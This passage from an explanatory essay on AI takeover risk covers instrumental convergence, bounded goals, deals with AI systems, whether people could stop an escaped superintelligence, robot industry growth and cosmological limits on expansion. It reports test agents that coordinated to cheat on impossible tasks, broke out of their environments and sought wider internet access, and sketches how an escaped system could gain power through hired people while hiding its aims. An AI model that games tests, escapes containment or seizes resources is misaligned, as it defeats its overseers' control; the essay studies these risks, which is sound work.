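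The two agents would agree about the value of absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome with certainty would give either one a perfect score. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless they already expect something very good or would lose a lot by trying. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world where many parties hold power and none can hope to get nearly all of it. The third premise therefore depends partly on the fourth, because a system has most reason to try to take everything if nobody could stop it.

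One agent can have more power without another having less. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would agree to whatever another suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### What trained systems have done

These theorems don't apply directly to trained systems. They all assume agents that choose optimally, and those about unknown goals also treat every way of reassigning values to outcomes the same. Training produces imperfect agents and favours some goals over others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but think rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

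There is now some direct evidence from an incident during OpenAI's testing of AI agents, which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated in August 2026. OpenAI had unintentionally set tasks with no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 agents coordinated to cheat, and hundreds of them broke out of their test environments.

Some of the agents' efforts had no specific connection to cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that the agents worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it might be useful to the group. Nobody had told them to acquire general capabilities, so this is close to what Omohundro predicted.

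The incident is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would seek resources without limit. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they gathered only modest resources. Some gave up their own working environments to pass information to others, so they didn't put their own survival first. Bostrom had already pointed out that software that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

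### A goal that can be finished

An agent with a bounded goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, would need no more steel once it finished, but it might still have a use for other resources.

Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32 or that they all meet the specification. It can check again, then build better instruments and check once more. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring resources for more checks.

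Suppose an agent gets 1 point if it has made a million satisfactory paperclips and 0 otherwise. When it finishes, it has a one-in-a-million doubt that it has succeeded. Each further round of checking, with repairs if necessary, halves the doubt. The expected gain from round k is then

gain = 1/1,000,000 × 1/2^k

If checking deducts nothing from the agent's score, every round brings some gain, so the agent never stops. If each round instead deducts a billionth of a point, the ninth is still worth doing because it gains about 1.95 billionths. The tenth would gain only 0.98 billionths, so the agent stops after nine rounds, with a remaining doubt of about one in 512 million. If the deduction were a thousand times smaller, the agent would do only ten more rounds.

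A bounded goal therefore leads to endless checking only if the cost of each round is zero or keeps falling about as fast as the gains do. Bostrom expects the cost of resources to keep falling. If the first round cost a billionth of a point and the cost halved with each later round, every round would gain 500 times what it cost, so the agent would again never stop.

The energy used by checking gives the agent a reason to stop only if it would rather keep that energy or use it for something else, and an agent that has finished its only task may have no other use for it. People could give it a reason by threatening to switch it off if it took more, but this would work only while they could carry out the threat. Otherwise the reason to stop has to be part of what the agent wants.

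### What would end the expansion

Designers could write a penalty for using resources into the agent's goal. The penalty would have to grow with the amount used, because a fixed penalty per round would allow an enormous final round. If each round uses twice the resources of the last, and the penalty starts at a billionth of a point and also doubles each round, the agent stops after five rounds. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such an AI would limit its own growth.

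A penalty for using resources is easy to get wrong. If it covers only the agent's own use, the agent can persuade someone else to use resources on its behalf. If it covers everyone's use, the agent gains by stopping other people from using resources. The penalty also has to be large enough relative to the reward for the goal. An agent that gets a point for every paperclip and loses a tenth of a point for the materials still gains from each one, so it will never stop making them.

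Another method, called satisficing, is to have the agent accept any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to Herbert Simon in 1956. If the agent with a million paperclips can accept a one-in-a-million doubt, it doesn't need to check again.

But a satisficing agent accepts any plan that meets its target, whatever else the plan does. An agent with a target of a million paperclips could make them itself and stop. It could also build a second agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, since that agent would certainly make the first million. Both plans meet the target, so the first agent has no reason to avoid building the second. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call building such an agent a surefire way to satisfice. Designers could tell the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, but they would again face the difficulty of measuring resources.

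Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At 10 per cent a year, a project that pays off in 100 years has to return about 14,000 times its cost to be worth starting. An agent that discounted this steeply would have little reason to seek resources from distant stars. But if it could take over the Earth in three months, the delay would reduce the value of doing so by only about 2 per cent. BoMAI is an extreme case, because it gives no weight to rewards after its current episode.

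Discounting doesn't set an end date for expansion, either. The agent today gives almost no weight to the benefit of a probe launched 100 million years from now, but, as Bostrom points out, it also gives almost no weight to the resources the launch would use. Weighing the two therefore gives the same result as it would for a launch now.

Risk aversion could also restrain an agent. Suppose it values control of all resources at 1 point, a modest but secure supply of computing power at 0.9, and shutdown at 0. If it already has the secure supply and would be shut down after a failed takeover, it will attempt one only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. An agent that valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept far worse odds. If the secure supply were a billionth of all resources, such an agent would attempt a takeover at any chance of success better than one in a billion.

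A superintelligence might, however, be more than 90 per cent sure of winning. A cautious agent may also see people as the risk. It has almost everything it wants, so it would gain mostly by preventing losses, and it could do that by disarming anyone able to switch it off. The same is true of the paperclip agent that keeps checking, and of Tarsney's easily pleased agent, which most wants the power to prevent the worst outcome.

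### Offering the system a deal

An agent that values a modest supply of computing power at 0.9 points is easy to satisfy, but it may not expect to be given anything. If it believes that people will soon shut it down whatever it does, it has nothing to lose and would attempt a takeover even with a 1 per cent chance of success. If people credibly promised it the computing power, it would need a 90 per cent chance. Tarsney's exception for agents that already have good prospects supports making such promises, since people can improve an agent's prospects without changing what it wants.

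Developers could make the promise conditional, offering computing power to a system that admitted to having aims they hadn't intended, or that helped them find such aims in other systems. The admission could be worth far more to them than the computing power. Omohundro suggests a harsher bargain, in which a system that would otherwise face destruction agrees to change some of its goals.

The company and the system would each need a reason to trust the other. The company could break its promise once it had the information it wanted, and a system that had read about people deceiving AI in tests might take any offer for another test. To make the system's promises credible, Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its word a final goal and let others verify this. Nobody can yet verify this in a large neural network, so the company would have to rely mostly on the system having an interest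 in keeping its word.

A system's interest in trading changes as it gains strength. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent stops trading once it can gain more by force, unless it also cares about the people it trades with. A deal could therefore restrain a system that wants little and might lose a fight. It would do much less to restrain a system that wants everything, or one that is nearly certain to win and can accept the deal while it prepares to fight.

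## What could stop it on Earth

The fourth premise is that nobody on Earth could stop an escaped superintelligence. How far a deal could restrain it depends on whether that premise is true. A program that has copied itself onto a rented server is still a long way from controlling anything, because it runs on somebody else's chips and stops if the owner turns them off.

### From being out to being in control

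An escaped program needs computers, electricity, money, and people or robots to do physical work. It could earn or steal money online and use it to rent computers and hire people, who wouldn't have to know what they were working for. Doing without people would be much harder, because at present humans do nearly all the work of repairing power lines, delivering fuel and replacing broken chips. If a system killed everyone tomorrow, it would soon lose power.

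A system could take control long before it could do without human labour, just as a dictator rules while depending on it. Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, defined an AI takeover in a Toronto lecture that November. He described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots", so that anyone who tried to stop them would do no better than one person trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

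A threat to human existence requires more. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) suggests that an AI that poses this threat might be deeply integrated with key systems, have goals that threaten people on a large scale, and be able to keep running without human maintainers.

### Decisive strategic advantage

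A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to override all opposition. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence would probably have one if it developed quickly. Leading technology projects are often only months or a few years ahead of their closest rivals. If a system goes from human level to far beyond it in days, a lead of a few months is enough for it to complete that transition before the next project's system begins it.

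If the leader and the follower both grow at the same steady rate, then

leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A leader with a three-month lead is only 19 per cent more capable than its nearest rival if abilities double every year, but eight times as capable if they double every month and about 8,000 times as capable if they double every week.

Bostrom adds that an AI could use its lead better than a human organisation could. Copies of one system may all share the same goal, so the AI would have less trouble with disloyalty and leaks. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to take over the world. Bostrom thinks an AI might lack the reasons people have for such restraint, including an unwillingness to risk what they already have.

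This case depends on very fast self-improvement, but the available estimates are consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion. It also assumes that a superintelligence would turn its superior ability into superior power before anyone reacted.

### The case that nobody could stop it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can predict who would win a conflict with a superintelligence without predicting how, just as they can predict that the chess program Stockfish would beat them without predicting its moves. They compare humanity to an Aztec soldier watching Spanish ships arrive in 1519, who could not have guessed that the Spanish had guns.

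The comparison with Stockfish assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A strong player who starts with an extra queen can beat Stockfish. Humanity would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, so the outcome depends on how large a disadvantage greater intelligence can overcome. The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the Aztecs greatly outnumbered the Spanish and still lost. But the Spanish also had local allies and brought smallpox.

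Christiano's scenario gives the AI a much better starting position. As Häggström (2026) describes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a large group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this might happen within six to twelve months, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain. He also thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people with very little chance of controlling it (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

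In the Toronto lectures, Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that a week later Christiano put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one in three unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires a superintelligence, these figures imply a chance of about 30 per cent that one built in that year would take over before the year ended. That is alarming, but it doesn't make takeover automatic. The 30 per cent is rough, because the one in three assumes no slowdown and the 10 per cent may not.

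These are one expert's judgements, which Christiano gave as a private citizen, not on behalf of the board. They carry some extra weight because he used to be less worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as someone who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such forecasts confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence. Humans 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they couldn't fly or cure an infection. If so, a clever system may have little power without tools, and good AI tools may make people powerful.

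Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people and organisations to stay in control, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. The controls include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the access it needs. A system that escaped its developer's controls would still face those of every bank, laboratory and power company it tried to use.

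They also made testable predictions, including that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiment in which an AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers counts a little against this, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is only a small sacrifice.

Intelligence and power are different things, but that doesn't show that a superintelligence would find power hard to gain. Someone with no money can found a company, hire staff and become very powerful, and each step looks ordinary at the time. A superintelligence could do the same through people who were glad to have the work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, also notes that they don't apply their account of how humans and AI will divide the work to superintelligence, because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent.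 Their account is therefore stronger as a forecast for less capable systems than as a reason to think people could stop a superintelligence.

### Rival systems

An escaped system might also face other AIs about as capable as itself. Häggström describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as close to recursive self-improvement, which makes it less likely that one system will have no rivals. People could then use one company's AI to search for another's, and they could run it on entire data centres while the escaped system had to hide.

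Rival AI systems would help contain a superintelligence only if they sided with people. Two systems with unintended aims might do better by dividing the world than by fighting over it. The agents that OpenAI tested in 2026 cooperated to cheat, though copies from a single developer are more likely to cooperate than systems trained by competitors.

Governments are rivals too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could upset the balance of power between states. They expect countries to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, to deter one another from seeking it. A large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage, but the threat is much less useful once a system has copied itself to thousands of places.

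Rivalry also discourages careful containment, and Christiano adds that the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company slowed down because its model had become dangerous, an adversary could steal the model and carry on. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly a year. He admits that few people share his view.

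### How fast robots could build an industry

A system that wanted to do without people would need robots, and the world doesn't make many that could replace a human worker. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They also made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were vacuum cleaners.

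Production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months, from a very low base. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The world's entire current supply of the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They assume people are in charge of the work, so a superintelligence might do better.

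Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast an economy could grow once machines did all the work. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today an extra factory is of little use without extra workers. If factories could also make robots to do the work, almost all output could go into building more factories and robots. Binder found that output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

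The first doubling would take several years, because the economy would start with few robots and few of the machines that make them. Electricity generation would need about four years to double and two more to double again. Binder assumes no new technology, so his estimate is cautious if a superintelligence is doing the engineering. Davidson and MacAskill at Forethought consider much faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They describe a sequence that starts with AI directing human workers, moves on to machines that copy themselves and ends with manufacturing atom by atom, and they discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

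How much warning people would get depends heavily on these growth rates. Suppose a system controls 1 per cent of the world's industry and the rest doesn't grow. The system would need between six and seven doublings to overtake everyone else combined, which would take more than six years at one doubling a year but less than seven weeks at one doubling a week.

Slow industry is a real obstacle to a system that has to build everything itself, in secret or against opposition, but a weaker one if people are willing to do the building. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. Companies would therefore have good reason to automate their factories and let an AI run them. The system could wait for them to finish, as long as nobody discovered its aims. So the need for robots may delay a disaster by years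 without giving people any reason to use that time to prevent it.

### Drastic measures

Clegg's suggestion of shutting down the power station would work if people knew where the system was and acted early. Both conditions could fail. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acting as senior US officials responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who or what was responsible. Even a system in a known place may have powerful defenders. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, asks whether people could turn off Facebook or X if those platforms did more harm than good, given how many businesses and users depend on them.

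Vermeer examines three options that the United States could carry out on its own, at short notice, once a rogue AI had spread around the world and become an immediate catastrophic threat.

| Option | Cost to society | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground | Massive damage to power, communications and computing; a risk of nuclear retaliation | Highly uncertain, and probably not a viable option |
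| Shutting down the internet | Severe economic harm; disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure | Might slow the AI's spread but wouldn't remove it; a complete shutdown is probably infeasible |
| Releasing other AI programs against it | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of these programs too | More promising than the others, but highly speculative |

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal walls cuts it to a tenth, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. The launches would look like the start of a nuclear war to other countries. An AI with shielded robots or backups might also recover before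 people did.

The internet can't be switched off from one place. The easiest target may be the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which are based in the United States. If these servers were shut down, most name lookups would fail within about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling hundreds of undersea cables and more than a thousand exchange points, and some traffic would still get through by satellite and private networks. People would also have to search for the AI without the internet.

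Some of the AI programs could copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Others could find the rogue AI and delete it. Programs of the second kind would have to be independent enough to beat an unrestrained opponent yet still obey people, and Vermeer suspects that no program could do both. Their main advantage would be that people would openly supply them with computing power, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for its own.

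Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that preventing the crisis matters most. Vermeer's study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. It also starts after the AI has spread. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that people could stop an AI at that stage, but doesn't show that they would fail against one they caught in its first hours. That makes preparation valuable, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers have fast, flexible containment measures ready.

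### Which barrier each side relies on

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out four ways humanity could survive, which they call survival stories, and describe a different difficulty for each.

| Survival story | Who relies on it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Science never produces extremely powerful AI | Narayanan and Kapoor, in part | AI keeps improving, with a great deal of money and talent behind it |
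| The world bans it | Yudkowsky and Soares | Developers are in a race, and each has reasons to continue |
| Its goals are compatible with human life | Bengio, and developers who hope to train safe systems | Resources are scarce, and people plan to control AI |
| People detect and disable dangerous systems | Narayanan and Kapoor; Vermeer, as a last resort | The more powerful the system, the more reliable the safeguards have to be |

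Christiano relies on several of these stories. The pause he proposes is a limited version of the second, meant to gain time for the third. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find a better one.

Rival systems and slow industry only give people more time to detect a dangerous system or agree on a ban, so neither is a survival story by itself. Cappelen and his co-authors are thinking of survival over thousands of years, so a ban would have to last that long. They suggest that people who favour a ban should be ready to use any serious AI accident to win support for it.

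Treating the four protections as independent can be misleading, because one cause may weaken them all. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the world is in an all-out race, and that each protection works 20 per cent of the time in a race and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. Each then works half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is about 21 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if they were independent.

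### Danger without an escape

Nielsen, a physicist, thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence makes available, whether an AI or a person uses it, and that the debate over whether people could stop a rogue AI misses this. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to help design and release a deadly virus. The system could cause a catastrophe without escaping or disobeying anyone.

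Its developer could train it to refuse, but other groups could build systems that didn't, or remove the safeguards from an existing one. Few people want to destroy the world, but some have tried. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. It made several attacks with chemical and biological weapons, which killed dozens of people, far fewer than it intended. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

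Nielsen argues that safety research can speed up AI development, because making AI obedient also makes it a better product, which brings in money. His example is training models on human feedback, a method that Christiano helped develop and that was crucial to ChatGPT's success. Nielsen doesn't deny that a rogue superintelligence is possible, but he thinks preventing one would still leave people with more destructive power than their institutions can handle.

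Nielsen's argument assumes that attack will outpace defence. It would be most convincing if there were a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, but he acknowledges that nobody yet knows of one. AI could also help people develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. He accepts that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, but doubts they could keep up if science suddenly moved many times faster.

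The danger also depends on whether humans or an AI hold the power. Police can arrest a cult member, and a government can deter another government, but neither can do much to a system that has copied itself around the world. Keeping AI under human control therefore removes some of the danger, even if Nielsen is right that much of it remains. A state could still gain a decisive strategic advantage with perfectly obedient AI. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a state with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rivals, and that rulers with automated factories and armies would no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

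*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper on protecting power grids, computer networks and other infrastructure from an attack by a superintelligence. If this protection worked, it would make little difference whether the attack came from an escaped system, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. But it would have to be in place before the attack and hold against methods its builders hadn't thought of.

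## How far physics allows anything to spread

A system that had defeated everyone on Earth could start using the planet's material to build more of itself. In Binder's model, a fully automated economy doubles about once a year. If a one-kilogram machine could keep copying itself at that rate, it would match the mass of the Earth after about 82 doublings and the mass of the Milky Way after about 140. But it could not take over the galaxy in 140 years, because nothing travels faster than light. Anything leaving Earth could get at most 140 light years away in that time, and only about 50,000 of the galaxy's 250 billion or so stars are that close.

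### Why exponential growth stops

Growth can be exponential only while there is unused material nearby. The solar system could supply it for decades, because light crosses the planets' orbits in hours and the planets contain enough matter for about 91 doublings. After that the machines need other stars. If they spread in every direction at speed u for a time t, the most space they can have reached is

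volume = (4/3)π(ut)³

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses this formula for a universe that isn't expanding. The volume grows with the cube of time, so it doubles whenever the travel time increases by 26 per cent. After four years of travel, the next doubling takes about a year. After a century it takes 26 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Inside the galaxy, growth would slow further once the machines had filled the thickness of the disc, because they could then spread only sideways.

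This is still fast compared with the age of the galaxy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross the disc in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Getting a 10-kilogram probe to that speed takes about as much energy as a large power station produces in half a day. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that such probes would copy themselves quickly, because a star system holds far more material than they need. It also mentions the opposing view that rapid growth may be unsustainable across a galaxy.

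### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. A self-copying space probe designed in 1980 needed 500 tonnes of machinery, but a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a machine of 30 grams, including its AI and its arms.

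The energy comes from the Sun, and the material to collect it comes from Mercury. Automated mines start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They launch Mercury's rock and metal into orbit around the Sun, where factories turn them into solar collectors. These send power back to the mines, which can then dig faster. Each batch of collectors takes five years to build, but growth is exponential, so the mines use up the whole planet in about 31 years.

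The finished collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into usable power. Large electromagnetic guns use that power to launch the probes, losing half of it in the process. Because the guns provide the launch speed, a probe only has to carry fuel for stopping.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket used for stopping | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy for all launches |
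|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80 per cent | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99 per cent | Matter and antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

With the 500-tonne machine instead of the 30-gram one, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

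Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rockets and dust as the weakest parts of their design. A fusion rocket would have to weigh more than a billion tonnes at launch to stop a 30-gram payload travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, and a fission rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter. At that speed, a grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits an unshielded probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that one probe in 31 would survive the longest trip, so they send 40 to each galaxy. With ten times as much dust, only about one in 700 trillion would survive. Shielding the probes or braking them against a galaxy's magnetic field might help, but they left both out to keep the design conservative.

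Calculations like these are rare. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be to build. It quotes Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop something like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI defends theoretical calculations with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. But it admits that it picked successful examples. Armstrong and Sandberg's design is good evidence that intergalactic travel is compatible with known physics, but much weaker evidence about how soon even a superintelligence could achieve it.

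The space industry of 2026 is a long way from mining Mercury. According to Ivliev, SpaceX unveiled a satellite in June that would serve as a small data centre, and plans up to a million of them. This is an ambition, and the satellites would depend on chips and rockets made on Earth. Ivliev thinks the decisive step is an AI-run space industry that can repair and extend itself with little help. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI might see no point in large-scale expansion. Ivliev replies that copies around other stars would be insurance against disaster.

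### The reachable universe

Even a perfect spacecraft could reach only part of the universe, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding. Under the standard model of cosmology, this expansion is accelerating, and distances between galaxies not held together by gravity will eventually double every 12 billion years.

Suppose the distances between galaxies already doubled every 12 billion years, and someone sent out a beam of light today. In its first 12 billion years, the beam would pass every galaxy in its path that is now within 8.7 billion light years. Galaxies would then be twice as far apart, so the next 12 billion years would add only half as much, 4.3 billion light years in today's distances. The 12 billion years after that would add 2.2 billion. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years, however long the light travelled.

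The real expansion rate is still settling towards that value. Taking the full history of expansion into account, Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. The region inside it, which Ord calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those people can observe. Telescopes show the others as they were long ago, and nobody here will ever see them as they are today (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025).

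About three galaxies leave the reachable universe every year. According to Ord's figures for the losses from delay, this is a tiny share of the total.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02 per cent |
| 100 million years | 2 per cent |
| 1 billion years | 20 per cent |
| 10 billion years | 80 per cent |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together with ours |

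For a superintelligence whose goal was to reach distant galaxies, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. It would therefore have little reason to hurry into space, and could spend centuries making sure nobody on Earth could interfere.

Speed matters much more than an early start. A spacecraft that kept up a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a tenth of the distance that light could, and so a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg get lower totals than Ord partly because they count only bright galaxies and partly because their probes coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes.

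No single system could control everything it reached. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if a civilisation spreads at 26 per cent of the speed of light, half of its final territory will be too far away ever to send a signal home. Near the speed of light, the share rises to seven-eighths. Distant copies of a superintelligence might keep the goals they left with, but the original could never check their goals or correct them.

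On the standard cosmological model, the fifth premise is false. A system from Earth could spread through at most about 20 billion galaxies, and cosmologists generally expect similar galaxies to continue far beyond that region. The possible threat is therefore enormous but finite. To come anywhere near the limit, a system would need the goal of spreading that far and engineering that is still only theoretical.

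### If dark energy is changing

The figure of 20 billion galaxies depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, staying constant. Some recent measurements suggest that it varies. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports that a survey of more than 20 million galaxies, combined with other data, gave evidence of this at three to four sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result that strong between once in 400 times and once in 16,000. The paper also warns that the best fit of the formula behind this result, taken at face value, would mean that people happen to live just after dark energy suddenly appeared and began to disappear.

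The evidence on dark energy was still unsettled in late 2026. In June, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported that the acceleration had survived a challenge. In November, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that the final results of another major galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) finds a 93.8 per cent probability of conditions that lead to collapse, but only within one simple model and given particular data and starting assumptions.

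A collapse of the universe would end the system's spread. If cosmic expansion only stopped accelerating, there would be no limit on distance, and a spacecraft could keep reaching new galaxies forever. Ord doubts that this would bring unlimited resources, since most matter may have decayed before anyone arrives. The system would still have reached only a finite region at any given date, because it could travel no faster than light. In a large enough universe, it would also eventually encounter someone else.

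### Meeting other civilisations

Alien civilizations may already be spreading towards us. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ask why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. They assume that intelligent life emerges only after several very unlikely steps. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2^6, or 64, times the chance of completing them. Most intelligent life should then arise far in the future, on planets around small stars that burn much longer than the Sun.

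Their explanation is that latecomers never get the chance, because expanding civilisations will have taken all the space by then. In their model, each civilisation grows until it meets another and then stops. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants, or a superintelligence that replaced them, could meet such a civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is 0.15 per cent of the number Ord considers reachable, so neighbours could stop an expansion long before it reached the cosmological limit.

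Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the assumption about unlikely steps. His model leaves it out and has just three inputs: how often a galaxy launches something that spreads, how fast it travels, and when launches could first have begun. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now even if just one galaxy in about a million had ever launched such a thing. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

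The absence of such machines here doesn't show that almost nobody builds them, or that they don't work. If the machines leave no room for people like us, then people will find themselves only in places the machines haven't reached, however many such places are left. Kipping accepts that, on one common way of reasoning, human existence is weak evidence of how full the universe is. An empty sky isn't conclusive either. Ord points out that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway here when its first light arrived, and one spreading at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as anyone could see it.

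Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilisation would mean some limit on how far the observers could later expand. Even a superintelligence that had overcome everyone on Earth might therefore have to share the universe with equally advanced systems.

### Limits on computing

The energy a system can collect also limits how much it can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least

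energy = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so the Sun's whole output would pay for about 10^47 erasures a second. An H100 chip uses around 600 million times this minimum for each operation, although an operation may erase many bits. Physics therefore leaves a lot of room for better computers.

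Some problems would still take too much computation to solve. Checking every possible state of a program with 300 bits of memory can take about 10^90 steps. If each step erased one bit, the Sun would have to power the computer for more than 10^35 years. A superintelligence might find a shortcut, but if none exists, greater intelligence wouldn't reduce the number of steps.

Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy. A colder computer also needs less energy. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be about a trillionth of what it is now, which could allow a trillion times as much computing for the same energy. A system might therefore gather its fuel early and wait to use it. Other researchers dispute whether waiting would help, and nobody knows whether hardware could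 work at such temperatures.

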